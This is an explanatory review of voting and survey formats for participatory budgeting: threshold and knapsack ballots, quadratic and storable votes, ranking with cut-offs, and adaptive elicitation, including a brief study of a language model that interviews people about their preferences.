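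A fixed threshold can hide large differences in value. Suppose there are 100 projects and voters approve those worth at least 10% of their points. If one project is worth 50% to everyone and five others are worth 10% each, everyone approves all six, and the ballots don't show which one is worth 50%. With a higher threshold, nobody would approve anything if one project were worth 10% to everyone and the other 99 less than 1% each. Benadè and colleagues proved that the distortion with any fixed threshold is at least on the order of √m, even with a lottery over the winners.

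If organisers draw the threshold at random for each vote, the distortion falls to the order of log m for a single winner and at most (log m)² for a city budget. They might draw from seven levels, doubling from 1% to 64%. Much of the best project's support will come from people who value it at around one of these levels, and a threshold near that level will reveal their support. With only seven levels, there is a reasonable chance of drawing a good one, but a city that votes once a year could draw a bad one and have to wait a year to draw again.

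Knapsack votes do badly in this theory. If every project costs the whole budget, each voter can select only one, and the guarantee is no better than that of choosing a project at random without looking at the ballots. Without a lottery, the distortion can grow exponentially with the number of projects.

These worst cases are a poor guide to typical votes. In the desert island experiment, knapsack votes did far better than this, and threshold approval had no clear lead. Threshold approval did best when Benadè and colleagues tested the formats on data from two Boston votes. But the format was new, so no Boston resident had used it, and the simulation assumed that voters could divide 1,000 imaginary points without difficulty.

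Asking voters how strongly they felt would also have made no difference in the 51–49 example if both sides had contained the same mix of keen and lukewarm voters, as may have been the case among the Zurich students.

### Bits are not effort

Suppose a survey lists 100 options and asks, "Is your favourite worth more to you than all the others put together?" The answer conveys one bit, but a careful respondent has to consider all 100 options before answering. Ticking five of the 100 conveys 26 bits, and someone who already knows which five she wants to support can do it in seconds.

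The ballots that use the fewest bits require the most calculation from voters. In the rule that Mandal, Shah and Woodruff designed for random questions, each voter rounds her values to the nearest multiple of 1/(128m³), where m is the number of options. With 100 options, that is 128 million steps between 0 and 1. She then multiplies many copies of these values by random numbers and adds up the results in tables. Software could do this for her, but only if it already had her values. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff acknowledge that counting bits is an "extremely crude measure" of mental burden and that people may find some longer answers easier.

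Counting the questions asked is slightly more realistic. Amanatidis and colleagues included comparisons such as "Is this option worth at least twice as much as that one?" because people may find them easier than stating a value. But their count leaves out the work of ranking the options. Sorting 100 options can take 525 or more comparisons, far more than the number of extra questions in their method. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) describes asking people for numerical values as burdensome and prone to error.

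Even on the richest of these ballots, voters evaluate projects one at a time, so they can't express that a bus lane and a bus shelter may be worth more together than separately. Rey and Maly point out that voters could instead evaluate every affordable set of projects, but that there are too many sets for this to be practical. Warsaw's citywide vote in 2023, for example, had 138 projects.

### When errors carry information

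The bounds so far assume that people rank options exactly according to their values. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) drops this assumption, and the order of the voting rules changes completely.

They compared plurality, where the most first choices win, with two rules that use the whole ranking. In a Borda count, each option gets a point for every option ranked below it. The Copeland rule picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. If people never make mistakes, plurality's distortion is on the order of m², the best possible without a lottery, while the distortion of the other two has no limit. Suppose everyone ranks the same option second out of four, and the first places are split evenly between the other three. That option wins the Borda count even if it is worth nothing to anybody.

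In the model with mistakes, people compare options with the same kind of random error as in the logit model for choice experiments. At a scale of 5, they get a comparison right 99% of the time when the options differ in value by 1 and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

At that scale, the distortion of the Borda count and the Copeland rule is at most 5.1, however many options there are. With 100 options, the distortion of plurality can be about 49. One reason is that many weak options can together take first-place votes from a good one, but adding options doesn't change how often people prefer one particular option to another.

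Errors help because people make more of them when they don't care much. In the 51–49 example, A's supporters value it only 0.02 more than B, so at a scale of 5 they choose A just 52.5% of the time. B's supporters almost always choose B. The expected result is 73 votes for B and 27 for A, which nearly matches the total values of 74 and 26. In the Borda example, people who saw no value in the second-placed option would not all rank it second.

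This is no reason to make ballots confusing. The model assumes that everyone has the same scale parameter, so only the strength of a preference affects how often someone errs. Suppose instead that A's supporters never make mistakes, while the ballot confuses B's supporters so much that they choose at random. A would then win by about 75 to 25, and B's supporters, who have the most at stake, would lose their influence. In New York, districts with less education had more overvotes, which suggests that errors do depend on who is voting.

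### How many projects should people approve?

Noise also affects the best number of ticks. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, studied how quickly different ballots identify the projects that would win if a very large number of people voted. Suppose a share p of voters tick the library but not the playground, and a smaller share q tick the playground but not the library. After N votes, the chance that the playground is wrongly ahead is at most e^(−rN), where

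r = −ln[1 − (√p − √q)²]

For example, if each voter has one tick, 10% might tick the library and 8% the playground. After 400 votes, the upper bound on the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is 64%. If allowing more ticks raised the shares who tick one but not the other to 30% for the library and 20% for the playground, the bound would fall below 2%. People who tick both or neither don't help to separate the two projects, so the best limit on ticks makes voters distinguish between the projects closest to the cut-off.

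Garg and colleagues found that voters should tick as many projects as there will be winners if their rankings contain little noise, but about half the list if they contain a lot, even when only one project will win. Real rankings from participatory budgeting and other votes looked more like the noisy case. Based on these data, roughly six ticks seemed best for choosing about four winners from a list of more than ten. Cities on the Stanford platform typically allowed four or five ticks, although they might fund six to ten projects out of 15 to 20.

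In Boston's 2016 vote, a sample of 400 people who each marked one project would have missed the eventual winner 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they had each marked two or three. Many voters placed the winner second or third, while the runner-up was often outside their top three. In some votes, ranking projects was no more informative than marking the same number, though it takes more work.

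The advantage matters most when few people vote, because the error with one mark would fall to about one in ten million after 4,000 ballots if it kept falling at the same rate. The comparison also assumes that all the ballot types would eventually produce the same winners, which was roughly true. On average, 92% of the top four projects from single marks were also in the top four when people marked two. Because Garg and colleagues inferred the marks from rankings, they could not test whether people choose their sixth project as carefully as their first.

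### Random error and shared bias

As Alipour and Goyal note, independent errors that average zero cancel out in a large electorate. Errors that everyone shares do not.

Suppose a playground is worth 0.11 to the average resident and a bike lane is worth 0.10. Voters rate both, and random errors give the difference between their two ratings a standard deviation of 0.3. The playground wins about 63% of the time with 100 voters and more than 99.9% with 10,000. Now suppose the bike lane is listed first, which makes everyone overrate it by 0.02. The bike lane then wins about 63% of the time with 100 voters and more than 99.9% with 10,000, so higher turnout makes the wrong result almost certain.

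The rules that Amanatidis and colleagues designed offer some protection against shared bias. If every stated value is between half and twice the true value, the distortion increases by at most a factor of four, even if everyone errs in the same direction. That limits the harm, but a fourfold increase could still cancel out the benefit of asking for values.

A more detailed ballot doesn't remove shared bias, and it may add more if people start relying on the same shortcut. If thousands of tired voters judge projects by price alone, their scores will agree closely, and the result will look precise despite the bias. When the bias comes from the order of the list, rotating the order across voters turns that bias into random error.

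## How do hybrid ballots combine two kinds of question?

On a detailed ballot, voters tend to give their least reliable answers about the options they know least, and a city can often do without those answers. Hybrid formats try to avoid asking for them, usually by combining a simple question about every option with a harder question about the ones that matter most to the voter. The table shows four hybrid formats.

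| Design | What the voter does | How officials count the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then refine | Picks five projects, then ranks them | Five points for first place, four for second and so on |
| An order plus a cut-off | Ranks every project and marks where her approval ends | They compare the projects that most voters approve in head-to-head contests |
| Simple votes plus a little intensity | Votes yes or no on each question, then adds an extra vote to one of them | They add the extra votes to the regular ones |
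| Optional detail | Ranks as many or as few projects as she approves | They count first choices, then add lower choices until a project has a majority |

### Choosing five and ranking them

Suppose a ballot lists twelve projects. There are about 479 million ways to rank them all, so a full ranking can carry 28.8 bits. If voters choose five projects and rank only those, there are 95,040 possible answers, or 16.5 bits. Of these, 9.6 bits come from choosing the five projects and 6.9 from putting them in order. The full ranking can carry 12.3 more bits because it also orders the other seven projects.

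A voter who ranks all twelve projects by comparing two at a time may need at least 29 comparisons, since each comparison gives at most one bit of information. With the hybrid, she can go down the list once and quickly judge whether she really wants each project. She can then sort the five she keeps with at most seven comparisons, for a total of at most 19 steps.

By this count, the hybrid is less efficient, because it carries 57% of the information for about 66% of the steps. It is still worthwhile if quick judgements are easier than comparisons, or if the voter has no real opinion about the order of the bottom seven. The count of 19 steps is also a best case, because a voter who keeps eight projects on her first pass has to drop three, and those are likely to be the hardest decisions on the ballot.

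Brest, like Kraków, has asked voters to choose and rank three projects, and Gdynia has asked for five. Two of the six formats that Yang and colleagues tested in Zurich were hybrids. In one, the students chose five projects and ranked them. In the other, they chose five and divided ten points among them.

On a five-point scale, the students rated selecting any number of projects easiest, with an average of 3.25, and spreading five points across the list hardest, with an average of 1.71. But their recommendations to cities followed expressiveness rather than ease, with the two hybrids clearly ahead of the other formats.

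The students' comments suggest they liked working with a short list. In explaining their top recommendation, students praised the narrower choice in 54 comments, 46 of which were about one of the hybrids. They complained in 105 comments that free approval gave no way to set priorities, and in 38 they called it overwhelming.

However, the hybrid with points had an unfair advantage. To save the students work, Yang and colleagues showed them only the five projects they had just ranked, so the students rated only the second half of a task that a real voter would have to do in full. The order of formats was also fixed, and the students used the two hybrids last, when they may have had a clearer idea of what they wanted, although they did not generally rate later formats as easier.

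In Zurich, ticking five projects produced much the same results without the ranking step, so the main benefit of ranking was that people felt the ballot represented them better.

### Sorting options before a quadratic vote

Quadratic voting collects much more detail than a ranking. Casting n votes for or against an option uses n² credits, so a voter's first vote on an option uses one credit, the second uses three and the third uses five. This increase discourages her from putting all her credits on her favourite, which would be her best strategy if every vote used the same number of credits and was equally likely to affect the result.

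With the quadratic price, she does best by making her votes proportional to how much she cares. If she values the options at v₁, v₂ and so on, and has B credits, the ideal number of votes for option k is

n_k = v_k × √(B / (v₁² + v₂² + …))

The resident who values the library at 40 points, the playground at 25, the bike lane at 20, the trees at 10 and the bus shelter at 5 would ideally use her 100 credits to cast 7.6, 4.8, 3.8, 1.9 and 1.0 votes, respectively. She can only buy whole votes, and rounding each figure to the nearest whole number would cost 110 credits. If she cuts the library to seven votes, she spends 95 credits, and the remaining five are exactly enough for a third vote for the trees, although her values justify fewer than two.

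Real respondents may do something similar. In a large online survey, *Quadratic voting in the wild* found that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue. People may have bought a vote on issues they felt neutral about to use up their last credits.

A quadratic ballot therefore asks people to compare options, decide how strongly they feel and manage a budget, all on one screen. Organisers have used it with long lists, including 107 bills in the Colorado House and 136 proposals in a Taiwanese government contest. Cheng and colleagues tested whether sorting the options first would make the ballot easier to complete.

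People using the new interface saw one social issue at a time, such as medical research or wildlife conservation, and either marked their leaning as positive, neutral or negative or skipped the issue. The voting screen then grouped the issues by these answers, and people could drag them into a different order as they voted. The comparison group saw a plain list in random order. Each of the four groups had ten people.

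| Options | Interface | Median workload (NASA-TLX) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Plain list | 39.0 | 2.3 minutes |
| 6 | Sort, then vote | 29.9 | 3.0 minutes |
| 24 | Plain list | 33.9 | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 | Sort, then vote | 42.7 | 12.0 minutes |

Sorting seems to have reduced the workload with six options and increased it with 24, but the groups were so small that both differences could be due to chance. Using a statistical model, Cheng and colleagues estimated a 78% probability that sorting reduced the workload on the six-option survey and a 63% probability that it increased the workload on the 24-option survey.

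Sorting had a much clearer effect on how people moved around the long survey. Consecutive vote changes were an average of 4.7 places apart in the plain list and 1.4 places apart in the sorted list. This difference is partly automatic, since the interface had put issues that people felt similarly about next to each other. Both groups made about 39 changes, so sorting reduced searching but not the number of adjustments.

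Interviews suggest that people used the effort they saved to think about the issues. In the long survey, eight of the ten people with the plain list attributed their effort to practical tasks such as rereading options or staying within the budget, compared with two of the ten who sorted first. Nine of those who sorted first talked about broader effects on society, compared with three of those with the plain list. However, only one researcher classified the comments, and the experiment did not separately test whether the final votes matched people's preferences.

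So for long lists, it seems more accurate to say that sorting redirected people's effort than that it reduced it. The evidence for an actual reduction comes from the six-option survey, where people needed help least. Twelve minutes is also a long time for one question. Participants received $15 and used a large monitor that showed every option at once, whereas a resident voting on her phone might give up sooner. (She might also benefit more from sorting, because scrolling through 24 options on a small screen is tedious.)

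### Is it enough to ask what matters?

A simpler way to measure intensity is to ask people whether they favour a policy and then how important it is to them. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten compared this method with a quadratic survey. They asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group gave the same ratings and also said how important each issue was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes.

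Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether the answers reflected how much people cared by giving respondents chances to act. Respondents could pledge part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

On gun control, the gap in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was largest with the quadratic survey. It was 0.59 standard deviations larger than with plain ratings and 0.38 larger than with ratings plus importance. On immigration, the advantage over ratings plus importance was only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.14. Quadratic votes were no better at predicting who would write about the minimum wage. For the later tasks combined, the advantage over ratings plus importance could easily have been chance (p = 0.27).

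The larger differences may also come partly from the scale. Many people choose "strongly favour" on an ordinary rating, but few spend half their credits on one issue, so the people at the ends of the quadratic scale are a smaller and more committed group. Suppose answers in both formats correlate at 0.3 with donations, but their standard deviation is 35% of the full scale for ratings and 20% for quadratic votes. The difference in donations between the two ends would then be 0.86 standard deviations for ratings and 1.5 for quadratic votes, although both formats predict donations equally well. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the quadratic survey increased along with the signal.

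The quadratic survey is still useful when nearly everyone gives the same rating. Most people strongly supported equal pay for women, so the plain ratings hardly distinguished between them. With quadratic votes, the proportion of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes in favour. *Quadratic voting in the wild* found a similar pattern. About 42% of people who gave a policy the highest rating wanted to know how they could influence it. Among people who strongly supported a policy with quadratic votes, that proportion rose with the number of votes they gave it.

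Asking for this detail can make more people drop out. In Cavaillé and colleagues' study, answering took about as long with quadratic votes as with importance ratings, but people first had to watch a 90-second video. About 6% of them dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. *Quadratic voting in the wild* reported "almost identical" completion rates of 65% for quadratic votes and 68% for ratings. But about 1,600 people started each version, so the gap has a margin of error of roughly three points and is compatible with the five-point difference that Cavaillé and colleagues found.

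People also rated the quadratic survey slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5. They changed their answers about five times in the quadratic survey, compared with once for ratings, which *Quadratic voting in the wild* interprets as a sign of thoughtfulness. Some of those changes were probably unavoidable, since anyone who runs out of credits has to take some back from an earlier answer.

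For most surveys, a question about importance seems the better starting point. It needs no video, and Cavaillé and colleagues suggest it may be enough for issues that are not highly politicised.

### A ranking with a cut-off

A ranking doesn't show which options a voter finds acceptable. She may rank a candidate last because she can't stand him or because she slightly prefers the others. An approval ballot shows which options she accepts, but not which of those she prefers. *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference* (Brams and Sanver, 2006) proposes two ways to collect both kinds of information.

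With preference approval voting, each voter ranks all the options and draws a line below the last one she approves. On a ballot with twelve projects, the line can go in 13 places, so it adds at most 3.7 bits of information to the ranking. If no more than one option is approved by a majority, the option with the most approvals wins. If two or more are, officials compare them in pairs, and one option beats another if most voters rank it higher. The option that beats each of the others wins. If the comparisons form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the option in the cycle with the most approvals wins.

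Fallback voting requires less work because voters rank only the options they approve. Officials start by counting first choices. If no option has a majority, they add second choices, then third choices and so on, until at least one does. The option with the most support at that point wins. If no option ever reaches a majority, the one with the most approvals wins.

One of Brams and Sanver's examples shows how much the counting rule matters. Here it is with projects in place of candidates.

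| Voters | Approved projects, in order | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Playground, library, trees | Skate park |
| 3 | Library, trees | Playground, skate park |
| 2 | Skate park, playground, trees | Library |

All nine voters approve the trees, which would win a plain approval vote. Under preference approval voting, the playground wins because six voters prefer it to the library and six prefer it to the trees. Under fallback voting, the library wins. No project has a majority of first choices, and when officials add second choices, the library has seven votes and the playground has six. The count stops there, before it reaches most of the votes for the trees.

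Brams and Sanver consider it an advantage that their rules can pass over an option that everyone accepts but nobody loves. They have in mind bland candidates who try to please everybody. A city choosing projects might reasonably disagree, since street trees that all nine residents approve could be a better use of public money than a playground that three of them don't want.

In *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences*, Kamwa points to a clearer advantage over plain approval. Neither hybrid rule can choose an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Plain approval can, because the two options tie if every voter approves both.

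Fallback voting also lets voters choose how much detail to give, from someone with one strong opinion who ranks a single project to an enthusiast who ranks all twelve. But officials treat an unranked project as rejected, even if the voter stopped only because she was tired. People with more time or confidence can therefore support more projects in the later stages of the count.

Under fallback voting, voters can also gain by withholding the detail the ballot was designed to collect. If the four voters who prefer the playground had ranked only that project, the library would have had three votes after the second stage and the playground would have won with six. Brams and Sanver note that voters can manipulate both rules by approving more or fewer options than they really approve of.

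### One extra vote

Storable votes let people show which of several decisions matters most to them. In the simplest version, each voter casts one regular vote on every question and adds a single bonus vote to any question she likes. On a ballot with four yes-or-no questions, the regular votes carry up to four bits and the bonus vote adds two.

Suppose 45 residents badly want a wheelchair ramp and 55 mildly oppose it because of the cost. With regular votes alone, the ramp loses. If 30 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents use their bonus vote on this question, the ramp wins by 75 to 65. In exchange, those 30 supporters have less influence on everything else on the ballot.

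In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez tested this idea on four propositions that Californians were preparing for the 2016 ballot, covering bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. They recruited 647 Californians online, asked how they would vote and had them divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. About half then received a bonus vote, and the rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting.

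In the simplified version, people chose one of four sets of coloured votes.

| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This keeps the main feature of quadratic voting, that a voter loses total weight when she concentrates her votes. With four credits, she could buy four votes of weight 1 or one vote of weight 2. Spreading the credits evenly over three propositions would give each vote a weight of about 1.15, which Casella and Sanchez rounded to 1.2. Participants didn't have to calculate squares or track a budget, but they couldn't give different weights to the propositions they voted on.

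People used the bonus vote fairly sensibly, with 74% putting it on the proposition they had given the most points. They had more trouble with the coloured votes. In theory, the single red vote was the best choice for only 24% of participants, given their points, but 40% chose it. Many people seem to have preferred one heavy vote to several lighter ones.

Neither system changed the result of any proposition. Because each system was tested in only one election, Casella and Sanchez drew participants at random from their data to create 10,000 simulated electorates for each. They measured welfare on a scale where 0% is what coin tosses would achieve on average and 100% means the side with more points wins every proposition.

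Casella and Sanchez also ran the simulations under different assumptions about how people cast their votes. When they combined the two groups of participants and averaged over these assumptions, majority voting achieved 89%, bonus votes 94% and quadratic votes 97%. A minority won at least one proposition in 18% of the simulations with bonus votes and 34% of those with quadratic votes. None of the differences in welfare were statistically significant, and majority voting did so well that it left little room for improvement.

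A minority victory does not always improve welfare, either. In the simulations that used participants' actual votes, welfare fell in 28% of the minority victories produced by bonus votes and 36% of those produced by quadratic votes.

The immigration proposition shows why a bonus vote can fail. In the bonus-vote group, opponents outnumbered supporters by 129 to 125, but supporters gave the issue more points in total. The final count of 181 to 170 implies that 52 opponents and 45 supporters used their bonus vote on it. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that those opponents had given the issue an average of 43.7 points and those supporters 55.9. Those supporters therefore gave it more points in total (about 2,500 compared with 2,300), but the bonus votes helped the opponents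 more because each had the same weight and more opponents used one.

Quadratic voting can register such differences, but it was less accurate because people favoured the red vote. Casella and Sanchez found that the coloured votes worked better in their data when everyone also cast a regular vote on each proposition. Adding regular votes makes the system more like storable votes, so its extra complexity is harder to justify.

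### What can go wrong with two questions?

People who answer two questions about the same options can contradict themselves. In Zurich, 34% of students gave at least one project fewer points than a project they had ranked below it, even though they divided the points right after ranking. In 18% of cases in a separate comparison, a student's top five included a project they had not approved when they could approve as many as they liked.

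Brams and Sanver's rules assume that voters rank every option they approve above every option they don't. A website can guarantee this by having voters drag a line into their ranking to separate the two groups. On paper, a voter can approve a library but rank it below a project she rejects, so officials need a rule for deciding which answer to use. If they reject such ballots, they may repeat a problem with ranked-choice voting in New York, where districts whose residents had less education had more invalid votes.

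Voters can also lose good options when they narrow the list. Suppose a ballot lists twelve projects and one of them is every voter's sixth choice. If voters rank all twelve, with 11 points for first place, 10 for second and so on down to 0, that project gets 6 points from each voter, slightly more than the average of 5.5. If voters choose and rank only five, it gets no points.

Voters' choices at the bottom of the shortlist are also unstable. Only 41% of the Zurich students ranked the same five projects they had earlier ticked. Another 36% changed one project, and the rest changed two or more. Ranking reduces the effect of these uncertain choices, because a project that just makes the list gets only one of a voter's 15 points, compared with a fifth of her support if she ticks five projects.

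Strategic voting is a greater risk if officials use everyone's first answers to draw up a common shortlist. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found that combining approval ballots with some multistage procedures encourages insincere votes. For example, a voter might approve a weak project she dislikes so that her favourite has an easy opponent in the final round. This doesn't work if each voter makes her own shortlist, because her first answer only determines which projects she ranks.

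Storable votes raise a different strategic question, since a bonus vote is most useful where the result will be close. Casella and Sanchez estimated that 63% of the Californians in the experiment deliberately chose the proposition they valued most, 23% chose at random and only 4% chose the closest contest. Voters might behave more strategically if parties advised them during a campaign where to put the bonus.

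Finally, a hybrid needs more explanation, and the explanation can influence the answers. Cheng and colleagues showed participants a video about quadratic voting and made them pass a quiz, but five of the 40 were still confused about how credits, votes and results were related. A few others began by giving an option four votes because the tutorial's example used four votes. In a city election, such an example could bias thousands of ballots in the same way. Organisers could reduce this bias by showing different voters different examples, much as they can rotate the order of the projects.

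## Can questions be adapted to each person or shared among many?

Most hybrid ballots still put the same questions to every voter. Organisers can reduce the work further with an adaptive format, which uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next, so people can skip questions that would add little. They can also give each person only a small part of a long questionnaire.

### Choosing the next question

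Suppose a city wants to know how much a resident would pay each year for a library extension. It assumes that the amount is between €0 and €64, and her true figure is €41. An adaptive survey keeps a list of the amounts that fit her answers so far. It asks whether she would pay the amount in the middle, removes the half that her answer rules out and repeats.

| Would she pay this much? | True answer | Amounts still possible | Chance that she answers wrongly |
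|---|---|---|---|
| €32 | Yes | €32 to €64 | 6% |
| €48 | No | €32 to €48 | 11% |
| €40 | Yes | €40 to €48 | 43% |
| €44 | No | €40 to €44 | 29% |
| €42 | No | €40 to €42 | 43% |

Five correct answers narrow a range of €64 to €2. The survey can also stop as soon as the decision is settled. If the extension would cost her €20 a year, the first answer is enough. (The last column assumes a logit model with a scale of 0.3 per euro, so she makes more mistakes when the price is close to what she would pay.)

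Market researchers developed similar methods for products with many attributes. In the hybrid conjoint methods that Paul Green reviewed in 1984, people first rated each attribute separately and then judged a few complete products. Richard Johnson's adaptive conjoint analysis, from 1987, used such ratings to choose later questions. Each person saw two products that she was predicted to like about equally and said how strongly she preferred one. The computer then updated its estimates and chose another pair. In *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, Dahan, Hauser and colleagues describe Johnson's method as the dominant adaptive method until their own work.

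The spread of web surveys increased the demand for shorter questionnaires. Toubia, Simester and colleagues note in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* that people tire faster online, while companies wanted to test many features.

In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester applied the halving idea to choices between products with several attributes. For example, a resident's preferences about playgrounds can be shown as a point on a map. Its east–west position shows how much she cares about closeness, and its north–south position shows how much she cares about equipment. A choice between two playgrounds divides the map with a line, and her answer shows which side her point is on. After several answers, the positions still possible form a shape with straight edges. With more than two attributes, this shape is a polyhedron.

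The program finds the direction in which the shape is longest, because that combination of preferences is the most uncertain. It then looks for two playgrounds that would divide the shape across that direction, near the middle. If a question offers four options, the program tries to divide the shape into four roughly equal parts.

### Is the most informative question the hardest?

If people never made mistakes, the best yes-or-no question would be one with equally likely answers, which provides a full bit. With mistakes, the information is

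I = H(q) − H(e)

where q is the chance of hearing "yes", e is the chance of a wrong answer, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose one question splits the possibilities evenly but is so difficult that people get it wrong 30% of the time. It provides 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits of information. For a second question, the researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that the true answer is "yes", but people get it wrong only 5% of the time. The chance of hearing "yes" is then 68%, and the question provides 0.90 − 0.29 = 0.62 bits, about five times as much as the first. The first question would need an error rate below about 7.5% to match it.

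But a question that divides the researcher's possibilities evenly isn't always hard for the person answering it. The first question in the library example splits the range in half, yet the resident finds it fairly easy because €32 is well below what she would pay. Toubia and colleagues rely on this difference. Their program searches for questions whose answers it can't predict, whereas Johnson's searches for products that the person is likely to find equally attractive.

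The two aims become more alike as the range narrows. By the third question, every remaining amount is close to the resident's true figure, so an even split produces a hard question. Toubia and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue when they gave 354 people twelve choices between executive education programmes, and 95% of those who began the choices finished them. However, each answer could provide at most two bits, so the survey had at most 24 bits from each person to estimate 18 values. It therefore probably ended long before most of its questions became very close.

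Mistakes on close questions also lead to smaller errors in the estimate. If the resident wrongly refuses to pay €40 and answers the rest correctly, the survey's estimate is €38 to €40, which is nearly right. If she wrongly refuses to pay €32 instead, the estimate is €30 to €32. She is less likely to get the easier question wrong, but the resulting error is about five times as large. Bits don't measure the size of the error, so a survey that maximises them may devote questions to settling a difference of a euro or two.

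### Recovering from an early mistake

After the resident wrongly refuses to pay €32, the survey never asks about a higher amount. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, identify this as a likely reason why the original polyhedral method did badly when answers were noisy. They instead treat possibilities that conflict with an answer as less likely, without deleting them.

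For example, suppose the survey treats each answer as 80% likely to be right. The resident wrongly says "no" to €32 and then "yes" to €16, €24, €28 and €30. The original method would conclude with certainty that the most she would pay is between €30 and €32. Under the new assumption, if all amounts were equally likely at the start, there is a 73% chance that she would pay more than €32. A single mistake would explain all her answers if her true figure were anywhere in the upper half of the range. The survey can then ask the first question again before going further.

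In simulations, allowing for errors and using prior information about people's tastes helped where the original method was weak. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia also ran a field experiment with over 2,200 wine consumers in three countries, and they say the results suggest that the new methods "show promise" compared with existing ones.

Careless answers remain hard to detect. The original polyhedral program asks only questions where every option is compatible with the person's earlier answers, so someone who answers at random looks perfectly consistent, as with a ranking ballot. In the executive education survey, estimates based on the early answers predicted the later ones about one time in four. The design aims for that rate when each question has four options, but random clicking would produce it too. Attention checks would help but would make the survey longer.

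### How much does adapting help?

Toubia and colleagues tested their original method on simulated people who each answered 16 questions about products with four attributes. They compared it with a fixed set of questions for everyone, random questions that differed between people, and a set they improved with data from a simulated pilot survey. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's favourite in new sets of products.

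| Simulated people | Fixed | Random | Pilot-based | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 66.8% | 75.0% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 59.0% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 43.8% | 42.1% | 42.3% | 41.8% |
| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 54.0% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 52.7% |

Adaptive questions did much better than fixed ones when people answered accurately and had similar tastes. But random questions did almost as well, so most of that gain came from asking different people different questions. When answers were noisy, adapting the questions made the predictions slightly worse.

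These figures come from a statistical method that uses everyone's answers to fill the gaps in each person's. Adapting the questions mattered more when Toubia and colleagues estimated each person's preferences from her own answers alone. For people who answered accurately and had similar tastes, it raised the success rate from 63.2% with random questions to 70.4%, still below the 75.0% from random questions and pooled data. Adapting questions therefore seems most useful when researchers need to understand one person and have few others to learn from.

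The survey of executive education can't show whether the advantage holds for real people, because everyone in it used the adaptive method. The estimated accuracy of their answers was, on average, between the two levels used in the simulations, so it is unclear which rows of the table apply.

### Interviews by a language model

The methods described so far need a fixed list of attributes. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues tested a more flexible approach in which a language model, GPT-4, wrote its own questions and chose each one based on the earlier answers. After a few minutes, the model used the conversation to predict the person's decisions on new cases, such as which articles they would like to read. These predictions were often more accurate than those based on instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled. People also said the interviews took less mental effort.

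The model's questions could raise considerations that people hadn't thought of, which is useful when they are still working out what they want. But this also makes the model's accuracy harder to interpret. If a question suggests a new reason to like an article, the person may use that reason when she judges the test cases. The model would then predict her decisions well partly because its question had influenced them. In a public vote, differences in wording would be a further problem, because two residents with the same views might hear different arguments.

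### Asking only what decides a vote

Election organisers only need to know enough about the voters to identify the winner. Suppose four residents are ranking a playground, a library and some trees. The city uses a Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | Playground, library, trees |
| Ben | Playground, library, trees |
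| Cara | Library, trees, playground |
| Dan | Not yet asked |

The playground and the library have four points each, and the trees have one. If the city chose the playground now and Dan turned out to rank the library first and the playground last, the library would have six points and the playground four, so the city's choice would fall short by two. At worst, choosing the library would also fall short by two, and choosing the trees by five. The city only has to ask Dan whether he prefers the playground or the library, because whichever he picks will win, wherever he ranks the trees.

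Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, turn this into a general method. They call an option's largest possible shortfall its maximum regret. Their program provisionally picks the option with the lowest maximum regret and finds the rival that could beat it by the most. It then looks for the voter and the question that could reduce that gap the most. It stops when the regret reaches zero or is small enough for the organisers to accept.

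They tested the program on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots that ranked all twelve candidates in Dublin North in 2002. The table shows the average number of pairwise comparisons per voter needed to be certain of the winner.

| Method | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen by regret | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Random questions with unknown answers | 20.6 | 31.2 |
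| Sorting the full list | 25 | 33 |

(The last row shows the most comparisons that a standard sorting method could need, so the saving compared with a full ranking may be slightly smaller.)

The savings were larger when the winner didn't have to be certain. In Dublin North, reducing the maximum regret to 18% of its starting value took 5.8 comparisons per voter, compared with 24 when questions were chosen at random. Lu and Boutilier's *Multi-Winner Social Choice with Incomplete Preferences* also reports considerable savings when choosing several winners.

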